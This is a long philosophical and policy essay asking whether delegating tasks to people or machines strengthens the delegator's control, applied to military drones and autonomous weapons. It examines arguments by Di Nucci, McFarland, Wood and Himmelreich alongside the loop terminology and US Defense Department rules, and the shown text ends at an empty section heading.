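# Does delegating control to a system strengthen or weaken the delegator's control? The argument and its application to military drones

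## Control, delegation and the kinds of military drone

A commander who wants a bridge watched can watch it herself or send a soldier. She can also have a crew fly a drone over it remotely, from the next valley or another continent, or launch a drone that navigates there and works on its own until it returns. In every case except the first, she delegates the task to a person or a machine. Philosophers, lawyers and soldiers disagree about whether this gives her more or less control over what happens at the bridge, and military drones have made the disagreement a practical one.

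The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci argued in *Are drones out of control?* (2016) that delegating a task to a person or a system normally strengthens the delegator's control. Opponents of autonomous weapons hold that people who let a machine choose whom to attack give up control of a life-and-death decision, however well the machine performs.

Both sides can accept a loose meaning of control: the power to make something go as one intends. Direct control is what the commander has when she lies in the grass with binoculars, steering or deciding the thing herself, consciously, while it happens. She has delegated control when another person or a system governs the thing for her, and she has chosen that person or system and told it what to do. She is then the delegator, and the soldier or the drone is her delegate. (Calling a machine a delegate is a convenience. Whether a machine can be one in the way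 a soldier can is itself in dispute.)

Direct and delegated control usually occur together, at different levels. When a crew flies a drone over the bridge, the pilot controls the aircraft directly, while the commander controls the surveillance by delegating it to the crew. The pilot also delegates to an autopilot, which keeps the wings level while she studies the camera feed. Asking whether a drone is under direct control is therefore rarely useful without specifying who has that control and what they control.

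### What a delegator can keep

Someone who delegates a task can keep control over parts of it. A commander who sends a soldier to scout a bridge can choose the soldier and the bridge, and tell him what to look for and when to come back. She can monitor him by having him radio in every half hour, and she can take the task back by ordering him home.

She can have some of these without the others. If the radio fails after she has chosen and instructed her delegate, she can do nothing more until he returns. If her superiors assign her a soldier she has never met, she sets the task but hasn't chosen who does it. A missile crew with no means of diverting its missile can watch on a screen as it heads for the wrong lorry, but can't take back control.

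Military rules address all four, though not always under these headings. The main American text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is a directive governing how the armed forces develop and use weapons that do part of their work unaided. It requires three senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three to approve them again before the forces field them, so the choice of delegate is mostly made by officials above the commander who will use the weapon. The directive limits the task by requiring a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that fit what the commander and operator intend, or else to break off or request more input from the operator. It also requires "transparent feedback on system status" for watching the weapon, and clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off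 so that they can take back control. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an analysis Just Security published that July.

A delegator chooses and instructs a delegate before it sets out, but can watch and recall it afterwards only while the link between them works. In war, the other side will try to cut that link. A drone that can carry on without it is therefore more useful to its owner, but also harder to call back.

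### What an armed drone does, in order

Seven things happen on an armed drone's mission, roughly in sequence. The first is flying, in the narrow sense of keeping the aircraft up and level. Navigating gets it to the right place. Searching means scanning the ground for anything of interest, and identifying means working out what a thing is, a tank or a tractor. Then comes selecting, which is settling on this tank as the one to attack, and then attacking, by releasing a weapon or by diving into the target. Aborting, or breaking off, can come at any moment before impact. (The US Air Force cuts up the part that concerns the target more finely, into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, and calls the sequence the kill chain.)

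Identifying a target is different from selecting it, though the two are easily confused. A commander may know that a lorry on the bridge is an enemy lorry and still want to leave it alone because it is carrying prisoners. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, which covers a week of United Nations talks on autonomous weapons in 2025, lists the word "identify" among the most debated issues. The chair's draft had described an autonomous weapon as one that can "select and engage" a target unaided, and delegations disagreed about adding identification. Adding a function narrows this kind of definition, because a weapon must then perform one more function unaided to qualify. According to the Greek outlet InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), the definition that states agreed in September 2026 names all three functions.

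A person or a machine can perform each of the seven functions, and the main kinds of drone differ in which functions the machine performs.

A remotely piloted drone has no crew on board. People command its flight and weapons over a data link. The American Reaper, like the Predator before it, can take off and land automatically, follow a route of GPS points and circle a spot at a set height. The remote crew does everything else, including interpreting the camera footage, choosing targets and firing.

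Other drones take control only at the end of an attack. The Switchblade 600 is a loitering munition, a small drone that carries its own warhead and destroys itself on the target. Earlier versions could pursue a target on their own after losing the data link, as Just Security describes. But an operator had selected that target and did most of the piloting, giving up control only for the final dive. Ukraine used a similar arrangement in Operation Spiderweb, its June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia. Operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones had software that could identify and rank targets, correct the flight path after the radio signal failed, and set off the charge on impact.

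Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy has done this since the early 1990s. In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic explains that users program the Harpy before launch to circle over a chosen area, where it searches for radar transmitters and destroys them without its users specifying which ones.

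| Function | Remotely piloted drone (Reaper) | Drone with automatic final approach (early Switchblade 600) | Autonomous weapon (Harpy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | Shared between crew and autopilot | Mostly the operator, until the final dive | Machine |
| Navigating | Crew sets the route, machine can follow it | Mostly the operator | Machine, within an area people set |
| Searching | Crew | Operator | Machine |
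| Identifying | Crew | Operator | Machine |
| Selecting | Crew | Operator | Machine, from a class people set |
| Attacking | Crew fires | Operator orders it, machine completes it | Machine |
| Aborting | Crew, while the link holds | Operator, while the link holds | Nobody after launch |

Real systems don't fit the columns exactly. A Reaper crew may fire a laser-guided missile, which steers itself towards a spot of laser light on the target, so a machine does a little of the attacking even there. The Switchblade differs from the Reaper mainly at the end of the mission, after a person has chosen the target. With the Harpy, the choice of target also passes to the machine.

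### In, on and off the loop

Soldiers and engineers describe human control over a system as "in the loop", "on the loop" or "off the loop", where the loop is the process of making a decision. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (Wood, 2026) uses these terms in their usual military sense. With a human in the loop, a person has a direct role in the system's decisions, which for a weapon means that someone must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system carries out attacks without needing approval, but a person can override it throughout. With a human off the loop, nobody can guide or override the system after launch.

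CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) is an American research programme for groups of drones that work together under one person. Its design for search-and-destroy missions keeps that person in the loop. Davidovic identifies three points at which the operator exerts control. First, the operator draws a box on the map in which the drones are to search. When the drones find something, they send her a suggested classification to confirm. They then request her permission to fire.

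The standard example of a human on the loop is Aegis, a ship's defence system that the US Navy has had since the 1970s. Its radar can track more than 100 targets at once, more than any crew could handle one by one. The commander chooses settings beforehand, called doctrines, that determine how much Aegis does on its own against each kind of threat. In the most automatic setting, it fires at whatever matches the doctrine, and the crew's job is to stop it if something looks wrong.

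The Harpy is off the loop. A newer example may be the V2U, a loitering munition that Russia deployed in February 2025. Just Security reports, citing Ukrainian intelligence, that it can find, select and attack targets where jamming has cut all radio contact, though there is little public evidence of how it behaves in practice.

A machine's place in this scheme can depend as much on a setting or an order as on its engineering. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on whether to attack, which puts the human in the loop. The same aircraft could presumably switch between the two arrangements without physical changes.

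The Pentagon's terms match the loop terms only roughly. A *semi-autonomous* weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected, and Just Security equates it with the human in the loop. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon lets an operator stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, which is close to the human on the loop. The Pentagon still classes this second kind as fully autonomous, because it can select and attack targets without further input.

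The loop terms and the Pentagon's definitions can classify a homing missile differently. Suppose a crew selects a particular warship and fires a missile that then guides itself and cannot be recalled. If the only test is whether someone can intervene after launch, the missile belongs with the Harpy, because nobody can override it. Under the Pentagon's definition it is semi-autonomous, because a person selected the ship. The loop terms describe whether someone can approve or stop an attack, but they don't necessarily cover who chose the target.

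### Delegating flight and delegating the choice of target

Much of the dispute about drones concerns whether a person or the drone chooses the target. A commander can delegate nearly all the flying and navigating, and much of the searching, while a person still decides what the weapon will hit. She can also delegate that decision to the drone. People call both arrangements "autonomous", but an argument that holds for one may not hold for the other.

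How advanced a weapon is does not reliably indicate whether it chooses its own target. The modern American Long Range Anti-Ship Missile can change course to avoid threats and continue to its target if it loses contact in the last moments. Davidovic still places it short of the autonomy that worries people most, because it does not choose that target itself. The Harpy, which is decades older and only looks for radar signals, does choose its own target.

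Under the US Department of Defense's directive, the operator of a semi-autonomous weapon must decide which targets to attack. The weapon may find, track and identify possible targets, point them out to the operator, rank the ones she has selected, time the shot and home in on the target. The operator may select a single object or a particular group, such as one formation of enemy tanks, but not a general class, such as a model of tank.

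The commander at the bridge might order a drone to destroy the three tanks now coming up the road, or to destroy any tank that comes within two kilometres of the bridge before dawn. In the first order, she chooses the targets and delegates the work of hitting them. In the second, she chooses a class, a place and a time, and the drone's sensors and software determine which objects fit that description. She doesn't know when she gives the second order how many tanks will come, or whether any will. At the September 2026 talks, delegates heard an explanation, recorded in a United Nations transcript, that drew the same distinction between a particular formation that military personnel have identified and a class of targets within which the system determines what to engage.

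It is sometimes unclear whether a person or the drones selected a target, as an example from Just Security shows. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones now hunt for single tanks in the area, they may be attacking targets that a person selected, or they may be selecting targets themselves from whatever tanks are there. The directive does not specify how closely connected targets must be to count as a group, so it gives the commander no clear answer.

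## The argument that delegating control strengthens it

In *Are drones out of control?*, an August 2016 guest post for the website GAEI, Di Nucci argues that delegating control strengthens it. His claim covers every kind of delegation, from bicycle locks to armed drones, and he does not distinguish between delegating a drone's flight and delegating the choice of target. He thinks anyone who accepts the claim will have one less reason to fear drones.

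Di Nucci begins with how unpopular drones are. The Guardian columnist Simon Jenkins had welcomed the prospect of a President Trump because he thought drone strikes would at least stop. Yet drones keep soldiers out of danger and might kill fewer bystanders, so both generals and peace campaigners have some reason to like them. Di Nucci attributes the unpopularity to a "bias for conscious/direct control", which leads people to see an aircraft with nobody inside it as a step towards losing control over violence in general.

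He makes three claims against this: delegating control does not normally reduce it, delegating control normally increases it, and both hold whether the delegate is a person or a system. The second claim is by far the boldest, because someone could accept that the commander at the bridge loses no control by sending a soldier and still doubt that she gains any.

### The lock and the expert

While Di Nucci was writing, his bicycle stood locked in the courtyard. Without the lock, he would have had to drag the bicycle into his office or spend the working day watching it. He thinks the lock guards the bicycle better than he ever could, so on his account he has more control over the bicycle than if he were standing next to it, and he also gets a day's work done.

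He treats this as an ordinary case of the division of labour, with its two usual benefits. The delegator gets time and attention back, and the delegate, who is or becomes an expert, does the task better than the delegator could have alone.

He also draws a parallel with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's work on "choosing not to choose". People often leave decisions to friends and relatives, or pay others to decide for them, because they lack information or fear making a mistake. Someone who lets an expert choose has still chosen to rely on that expert. Di Nucci thinks that a person who deliberately gives up direct control is likewise still exercising control, and does so more effectively if the delegate is better placed to handle the task.

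### Control without controlling

Much of the reasoning behind the essay comes from an earlier chapter, *Who's Afraid of Robots?* (2014), by Di Nucci and Filippo Santoni de Sio. They distinguish control from controlling. Controlling is an activity, such as steering or watching, while control is a capacity that a person can have while doing nothing. Someone who has learned to walk has control of her steps without attending to them. A person can also do a great deal of controlling and have no control. A security guard may watch the entrance of a bank all night and discover in the morning that thieves have robbed the bank from underneath. A man who can't play tennis can't control his shot, however hard he concentrates on the ball.

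On this view, anyone who masters a skill delegates control to her own body. A tennis player stops looking at her racket because she has become better at tennis. Delegating to a machine is supposed to work the same way, except that the control passes to something outside the body. The chapter's example is an office corridor where the lights come on when someone walks in. The staff have more control over their energy use with less effort, because they no longer have to flip a switch and can't waste electricity by forgetting to turn the lights off.

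In 2014, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio distinguished a stronger claim, that outsourcing the activity of controlling *may* result in more control, from a weaker one, that it need not result in less. They didn't choose between the two, since either is enough to answer someone who fears technology because it seems to take control away. By 2016, Di Nucci had gone further, claiming that outsourcing "normally" results in more control.

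According to the argument, delegation empowers people only as long as they keep overall control of the system. If staff voted for automatic lights at a department meeting and could vote to remove them at a later one, they have control even without an off switch. They do not control the lights if university administrators installed them and the staff have no influence over the decision, even if the lights suit them well.

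The condition is stricter for drones. A political leader who approved the use of autonomous drones may be responsible for what they do, but she no longer controls them if she has no shut-down button.

The chapter also identifies two risks that make direct, conscious control preferable. One is that the routine guiding a person's behaviour may conflict with her wider goals, as when a driver who meant to stop at the chemist's drives straight home. The other is that someone else may take over while her attention is elsewhere. An enemy who feeds a drone false navigation signals would do something similar.

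The same chapter quotes the philosopher Gilbert Ryle to show that ordinary walking needs no supervision. Ryle observed that adults walk along pavements without minding their steps, while a mountaineer on icy rocks in the dark thinks about what he is doing. But the mountaineer pays attention because the ground is treacherous and a slip could kill him, not because he is a worse walker than the pedestrian, and war seems more like his situation than the pedestrian's.

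Di Nucci later developed the idea in a book. *The Control Paradox* (2020) describes people introducing new technologies to improve their control over a task and then fearing that the same technologies are taking control away. This describes what people want from technology and leaves open how often they get it. One chapter deals with drones and autonomous weapons. The title of another, on smartphones, includes the phrase "from Empowerment to Surveillance" and pairs "local control" with "global control", which suggests that a user might gain control over small tasks and lose it over something larger.

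The book also extends the argument to politics. Voters delegate power to representatives to govern themselves better, and then feel disempowered. Di Nucci thinks this lack of direct control may help to explain populism, and he offers a better understanding of delegation as a possible solution. His diagnosis resembles the one he gave for the fear of drones, but here he takes the feeling of lost control seriously as a political force. Santoni de Sio went on to look for the limits that the 2014 chapter had called for. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), he and van den Hoven proposed two conditions that an autonomous system must meet if people are to keep meaningful control of it.

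### The argument in steps

Together, the essay and the chapter support an argument along these lines:

1. To control something is to have the capacity to make it go as one intends. This does not require steering or watching it.
2. Choosing to delegate is a way of exercising that capacity.
3. People normally delegate to someone or something that will do the task better than they would.
4. When a better delegate does the task, and the delegator keeps overall control of the delegate, things are more likely to go as she intends.
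5. So delegating a task normally gives the delegator more control over it.
6. None of this depends on whether the delegate is a person or a system.
7. So people who delegate military tasks to drones normally gain control over their missions.

The requirement of overall control in step 4 comes from the chapter by Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio. In the essay, Di Nucci no longer makes this a condition and says only that people will normally retain control over drones.

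Control seems to be a capacity, as the example of the bank guard shows, although people disagree about how to measure that capacity. The later steps of the argument are less certain.

### Whether the choice to delegate preserves control

A man who sells his house exercises control over it by selling it, but afterward he can't repaint the front door. His choice shows that he had control when he made it, but doesn't show how much he has now. Sunstein's parallel has the same limitation. A diner who tells the waiter to choose her dish has made a choice, but she has no say over the dish unless she can send it back.

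Formal models of delegation differ on what the delegator hands over. *Reasoning About the Transfer of Control* (2014) presents a logic in which agents delegate by transferring control to one another. It contrasts this with earlier work by Norman and Reed, in which, roughly, agents delegate responsibility instead, and it describes an extension by Gerbrandy in which several agents can share control. If the delegator transfers control outright, she has less of it afterwards. Di Nucci's argument requires something closer to sharing, as when a commander sends out a scout who will come back when she radios him.

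Di Nucci has a good reply available in the 2014 chapter. A delegator who can reverse her decision keeps exercising control for as long as she lets it stand. For example, he still exercises control over his locked bicycle because he can unlock it whenever he wants to go home.

He could also say that control doesn't always require being able to intervene later. A skilled darts player controls where her dart lands, even though she can't change its path once she has thrown it. If a delegate is reliable enough, the delegator can likewise exercise all her control beforehand. This seems correct too, but he would be conceding that control is preserved by the delegate's reliability rather than by the choice to delegate. The analogy is also limited because an enemy, unlike a dartboard, can move.

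### Being better off and having more control

Sunstein's cases show that people often do well to let others choose, but not obviously that they gain control by doing so. In *Choosing Not to Choose*, Sunstein (2014) concludes that whether to choose actively or leave the choice to others depends largely on how burdensome the decision is and how much harm errors would do. A patient who leaves her treatment to a surgeon may avoid weeks of worry and a bad mistake. But a sensible guardian can provide the same benefits to a small child who has no control over the guardian's choices.

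The office lights example supports the same objection to Di Nucci. If administrators impose lights that suit everyone, the staff are better off, but they have no control over the lights according to the account he himself gives with Santoni de Sio.

The delegate's expertise also doesn't establish that delegating strengthens control, because people can accept that expertise and still describe the result as a loss of control. *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility* (2019), a page in the archive of the scholar Ian Kerr, considers the prospect of expert robots and the choice between leaving decisions to fallible people and delegating them to the robots. It describes delegating as "relinquishing control to the machines", whereas Di Nucci would call the same handover a gain in control.

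He could best answer that the expert he has in mind knows the delegator's preferences as well as the available options. For example, a singer might rather keep her voice than have the treatment most likely to cure her. A surgeon who knows this can bring about what she wants more reliably than she could by choosing among operations she doesn't understand. She gains control over the outcome by giving up control over which operation is used.

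This works for the singer. It also works for the lock, because all Di Nucci wants from it is to find his bicycle where he left it. It works less well when the delegator doesn't know what she wants until she sees the particular case. A commander who would spare an enemy lorry because it is carrying prisoners may not have thought about prisoners when she gave the order. Her delegate can't act on a preference she hasn't yet formed, unless it can work out what she would have wanted.

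Di Nucci's diagnosis that people overrate direct control has some experimental support. In *The Intrinsic Value of Choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) gave participants a simple task in which they could win or lose money by making a decision themselves or delegating it. Participants gave up potential earnings to keep control of their own payoff. That looks like the bias Di Nucci describes, but overconfidence didn't explain it, and the title suggests that people value choosing for its own sake. Someone who knowingly gives up money for the chance to decide wants something that delegation would take away, and isn't confused about what control is.

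Di Nucci could answer that a commander should not risk other people's lives for the satisfaction of deciding things herself. That is surely right, but it is an argument about the value of direct control, and his essay was supposed to show that people misunderstand what control is.

### People and systems

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio anticipate the complaint that a drone may short-circuit and go astray in a way that a person's own arm does not. They answer that bodies malfunction too, and that machines may even fail more predictably, because people designed them. Nor do people have perfect knowledge of themselves. The chapter mentions Freudian slips, and experiments in which reading words associated with old age apparently made participants walk more slowly without their noticing. (The authors acknowledge the controversy over whether such experiments replicate, and say that little in their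 argument depends on them.)

The reply shows that self-control is less perfect than people imagine, but not that every external system is as good a delegate as a trained body or soldier. The point about predictable failure is convincing for corridor lights, which can fail in only a few ways, but less so for software that must recognise a tank under camouflage netting, because the software's designers can't list in advance everything it might mistake for a tank.

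### How much "normally" allows

If "normally" means "in most cases", the claim is probably true. People constantly delegate to locks, thermostats, colleagues and so on, usually with good results. But armed drones account for a tiny share of all delegation, so we can infer little about them from what is true of most cases.

"Normally" could also mean "when delegation works as it should", with a superior delegate and a delegator who keeps overall control. The claim is then very hard to deny, but it doesn't establish that anyone delegates to drones under those conditions.

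The claim is more useful when read as a presumption. Anyone who says that drones are out of control must then identify something that makes them an exception, and the lack of a pilot on board isn't enough. Di Nucci seems to intend roughly this reading, since he writes that there is no "principled reason" to think that drones will limit control and describes his account as the starting point for discussing other problems. On this reading, the argument succeeds against a common but poor objection to drones.

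Critics can still look for exceptions in people's reasons for delegating. Di Nucci's argument assumes that people hand a task over because the delegate will do it better. In a footnote, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio allow that market pressure might lead people to automate office lights even if automation is no more reliable. A commander might similarly send an autonomous drone because jamming would cut off a piloted one, even though she believes her crew are better judges of targets.

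The reply would be that the crew aren't really available to her. With the link jammed, her alternative to sending the drone is to send nothing, and the drone may well give her more power over what happens at the bridge. But Di Nucci claimed that the lock guards the bicycle better than he would, whereas the drone is only better than having nothing there.

Overall control can also weaken after a delegation has begun. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), a paper on AI agents that pass tasks along chains of other agents, warns that human overseers who receive too many requests to verify steps may start approving them without much thought, even though they keep the formal power to refuse. The paper suggests adding "cognitive friction", meaning deliberate obstacles that make people stop and think. A defender of delegation could fairly say that bad oversight is to blame and that better oversight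 will fix the problem. But better oversight uses up some of the attention that delegation was meant to free.

### From remote pilots to weapons that choose targets

Di Nucci discusses American strikes. According to the Obama administration figures he cites, strikes by drones and crewed aircraft killed between 2,372 and 2,581 enemy combatants and between 64 and 116 civilians from 2009 to 2015. He notes that other estimates put civilian deaths as high as 800. He objects that drones make these killings politically easier to carry out, a worry he developed in *Drones and the Threshold for Waging War* (2017), but he does not think that anybody lost control.

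In the drone strikes, people chose the targets and remote crews fired at them. Because a Reaper's ground crew still have direct control over the decision to attack, describing the crew is enough to correct a critic who believes that nobody controls the drone. The correction doesn't require a theory of delegated control.

The theory matters much more for a weapon that chooses its own targets, but the essay contains no example of one. Di Nucci set out to answer the fear of losing control of life-and-death decisions. His American cases can't show whether people keep that control when they delegate the decision to a machine.

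His argument might still apply to such weapons. Suppose the commander sends the drone to destroy any tank near the bridge, and it can tell a tank from a tractor in the dark better than her crew can. The result will then be closer to what she intends, because the drone will hit more tanks and fewer tractors. If she gave the same order to a platoon, she would also be leaving the choice of individual tanks to others. Critics therefore need to do more than point out that someone or something else now makes that choice.

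But this drone differs from the lock in two important ways. Di Nucci knows that his lock will stay locked all afternoon, while the drone has to classify objects that the commander has never seen. Di Nucci can also open the lock with his key, but if the drone is like the Harpy, nobody can stop it after launch.

Under the 2014 chapter's standard, the people who launch a Harpy no longer control it, though they may be responsible for what it does. Aegis better meets this standard because its crew can stop it from firing. Anyone who wants to extend the 2016 conclusion to the Harpy must therefore weaken or abandon the requirement for a shut-down button.

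There is a case for doing that. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio state the requirement tentatively and admit that exact criteria for control are hard to establish. They were also writing about control of the drones, whereas the essay concludes that people gain control over "the overall task or mission". A commander who can't recall her drone may still have made it much more likely that no tank crosses the bridge, just as the darts player controls where the dart lands. Opponents of autonomous weapons usually ask the narrower question of whether a person controls the decision to kill the people in a particular vehicle. Delegating to the drone could give the commander more control over whether tanks cross the bridge but less control over who is killed there.

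The essay also leaves the slippery-slope argument unanswered. Di Nucci describes the fear that the immediate benefits of drones will lead people to delegate more and more tasks until they lose control over decisions about life and death. He suggests that this slide may be implausible but does not try to refute it, because he thinks the argument as a whole depends on a mistake about control. That would answer the fear if delegation never reduced control, but he claims only that it does not normally do so. A weapon that chooses its own targets and that nobody can call back is a plausible exception.

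## The argument that limits set in advance keep autonomous weapons under control

Some writers on the law and ethics of war argue that people can control a weapon through limits set before launch, even when it chooses its own target and nobody can call it back. These advance limits restrict where the weapon may attack, for how long, with what munitions and against what kind of target. The Harpy's search area is one example.

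### An earlier decision in place of a live one

The legal scholar Tim McFarland argued in 2018, on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), that autonomous control is a form of human control. A computer runs an autonomous weapon using software that people wrote, which takes readings from sensors and sends instructions to the weapon by a process that people defined. McFarland concludes that the software doesn't take the weapon away from its operators, because they control the weapon through the software.

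On this view, a commander who considers using an autonomous weapon is choosing between a decision that someone makes during the attack and a decision process that people defined earlier and a machine carries out. The choice is not between a human decision and a machine decision, because people also chose the machine's method, even if it differs from a person's. For example, a soldier might recognise a tank by its turret, while the weapon might recognise it by its radar reflection.

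McFarland accepts that the kind of decision humans make may change. Some operators will still select every target, while others will make "broader, more policy-like decisions" and leave individual targets to the software. The commander at the bridge makes a decision of this second kind when she orders a drone to destroy any tank that comes near before dawn.

McFarland is right that a machine following instructions hasn't taken control from anyone. But people can write software without being able to make it do what they intend. He sets malfunctions aside, yet software can also run exactly as written and do something its programmers never foresaw. The argument is weaker still for software that learns to recognise tanks from thousands of photographs, because people choose the photographs and the training method, but nobody writes the rule that the software ends up using.

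McFarland doesn't claim that human-written software is enough for *meaningful* control, though. He thinks meaningful control requires people to take whatever measures will make the operation follow the commander's intent and the law, and to use an autonomous weapon only as far as they can show that it allows this. Sometimes, but not always, a person will have to stay in or on the loop. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) counts him among the more permissive commentators, but his position allows for quite strict requirements.

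Deveraux (2026), in an American military monograph, goes further and claims that people are always in control of lethal autonomous weapons because they design the weapons, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. If that were enough, no autonomous weapon could ever be out of control, however badly its users misunderstood it.

### Making the rules and firing the weapon

Nathan Wood, in *Ethics and Information Technology* (published online in November 2025 and in the 2026 volume), says more about what people must know and do before launch. He borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* (The Conversation, 2016) between the firing loop, in which the weapon selects and attacks targets, and the earlier policy loop, in which someone makes the rules the weapon will follow. Welsh's example is Patriot, an American air-defence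 system that selects targets using rules that programmers keyed in.

Wood thinks control depends on the policy loop. He can therefore say that a weapon is wholly outside human control while it is deployed, and yet that its user has meaningful control over it, because she exercised that control when she set the rules. Soldiers who lay anti-tank mines or fire long-range artillery can't steer the result afterwards either, and Wood doesn't think this makes using them inherently wrong.

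Some of the limits he describes come from the hardware. A drone with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building. Commanders add limits on place and time. They also set the targeting rules, including which sensors must give matching results before the weapon attacks, what confidence level the software must reach, and which markings rule out an attack.

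### Tanks and bulldozers

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibrations in the ground to find large vehicles with powerful engines. He says two real weapons, the Brimstone missile and the Brilliant Anti-Tank submunition, use some of these sensors. The weapon in his example can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a heavy farm vehicle. He argues that a commander can use it responsibly if she avoids places and times where it is likely to mistake such vehicles for tanks.

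Suppose the commander at the bridge has enough of these weapons to attack everything they detect, and that ten tanks, twelve tractors and eight bulldozers will come within range over one day. These numbers are invented to show how the limits combine. Each row adds a limit to those above it.

| Limits on the weapon | Tanks attacked | Tractors attacked | Bulldozers attacked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None except range | 10 | 12 | 8 |
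| Stay away from farmland and the building site | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Attack only between midnight and 4 a.m. | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Attack only if a night-vision camera also recognises a tank | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The limit on place protects the tractors in the fields and the bulldozers at the building site, but not the ones on the road. By midnight the farmers have gone home, and the only civilian vehicle left is a bulldozer clearing rubble. The weapon doesn't attack it because the blade is visible on camera. A limit on munitions wouldn't change these numbers, but a smaller warhead would do less harm to anyone standing near a vehicle the weapon attacked.

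With these limits, the commander has eliminated every mistaken attack, but seven of the ten tanks now get past. Wood recognizes that limits can be too strict. Tanks crossing soft ground may cause very little vibration, so he would let a commander switch off the requirement for a seismic match there. She would then have to decide whether the remaining sensors were good enough.

She must also know a lot about the area. The table makes the choice look easy because it shows where every tractor will be. A real commander would have to estimate this from maps, scouts and the habits of local farmers, and could be wrong.

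These limits also do not protect a tank crew that is trying to surrender, because the tank is still loud and heavy, still looks like a tank, and is still in the permitted area at the permitted time. To spare the crew, the commander would need a weapon that could recognise surrender, or a person who could watch and call off the attack.

Wood doesn't expect limits to prevent every error. He thinks the commander has meaningful control if she knows that the weapon may confuse a bulldozer with a tank, takes precautions, and launches it anyway, even if it then hits a bulldozer. He compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside. The soldier controls the grenade even though he doesn't control all the effects of throwing it.

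Wood applies the same reasoning to a man who fires blindly into the air. The man can't control where the bullets land, but he controls his gun and uses it with gross negligence. So a user can have meaningful control, in Wood's sense, and still act wrongly. In a companion article, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), Wood replies to critics who say that autonomous weapons can't reliably tell lawful targets from protected ones. He thinks the critics overlook how militaries develop and deploy these weapons.

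### Extending the will and offloading it

On Wood's account, a user who launches a machine controls it only if she understands it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and to limit it sensibly. The machine is then a "will-extending" system, because it carries out what she has decided she wants. If she wants every armoured vehicle in one grid square destroyed and sends a suitable weapon, each armoured vehicle it attacks is one she meant it to attack.

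A "will-offloading" system takes over some of the deciding. Wood's main example is decision-support software, which sifts intelligence and recommends targets to an analyst. The analyst may approve every strike and still contribute very little judgement of her own, because the recommendation shapes how she sees the case from the start. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, reduces her contribution further. Wood therefore thinks a person in the loop can have less control than a commander whose weapon is off the loop.

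He considers the objection that the two cases are alike, since a senior officer sets the recommendation software's parameters just as a commander sets a weapon's. He answers that the commander knows the weapon will soon be out of her hands, so she has to think through the whole engagement in advance, including who might be nearby and what could go wrong. The analyst gets involved only after the software has produced its answer.

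This argument is persuasive when the commander is careful and the analyst is hurried, but analysts can also be careful, as Wood allows, and commanders can be hurried. If planning software proposes a search area and a set of target rules, and the commander accepts them after only a glance, she has offloaded her will before the weapon takes off. The distinction seems to depend more on how people use a system than on whether it is a weapon or an advisory tool.

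### Control over a risk

*Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich 2019) defends the commander's control for a different purpose, to answer a question about responsibility. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, had asked whom to hold responsible when an autonomous weapon is involved in an atrocity. The worry is that nobody can be held responsible, because the machine isn't a moral agent and the commander didn't control its decision. Himmelreich's test case is a drone that bombs a column of surrendering soldiers because it mistakes them for legitimate targets.

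He offers a definition that he calls "robust tracking control". A person has control over whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

1. if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation; and
2. if she didn't give it, the outcome would occur in none of them.

These conditions are sufficient for control. Himmelreich leaves open whether they are also necessary and which situations count as relevantly similar. Making an outcome more likely isn't enough for control. The second condition fails if another unit might bomb the same compound without the commander's order, so he assumes that commanders' areas of authority don't overlap.

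A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time passes the test, because the weapon bombs the compound if she gives the order and doesn't otherwise. A commander who sends a weapon to patrol a large region, without communication, and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs any particular target, because in similar situations the same order might have led it to bomb something else, or nothing.

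Himmelreich thinks this second commander still controls whether there is a weapon in the region that might bomb some target. He calls this a "probabilistic outcome". By giving or withholding the order, she controls whether people are exposed to a risk of harm, but not which harm occurs.

Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies, but he is plainly responsible. Because the killer has bad intentions and the commander may not, Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue chief who sends rangers on a dangerous mission to save an injured climber. The climber and a ranger die. The chief may not deserve blame, but she must answer for taking the risk.

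Himmelreich recognises that many people will want to hold the commander responsible for the particular bombing, not only for the risk. He sets out three claims that can't all be true: she doesn't control the particular bombing, responsibility requires control, and she is responsible for that bombing. He rejects the third. Other philosophers reject one of the first two, which leaves her responsible for the bombing itself. Any of these views can close the supposed gap in responsibility.

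This argument answers Sparrow fairly well. It shows less about control in the sense of making things go as one intends, because Himmelreich's definition doesn't require the outcome to match what the commander wanted, or the weapon to work well. A commander who releases a drone that attacks at random has just as much control over whether people face the risk of attack as one who releases an accurate drone.

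Limits set in advance supply the missing control. If a commander can choose among several orders, each with a different area, time and set of targeting rules, she can control whether there is a risk, how large it is and who bears it. At the bridge, she could choose between an order that endangers twenty civilian vehicles and one that endangers none.

### Keeping control and gaining it

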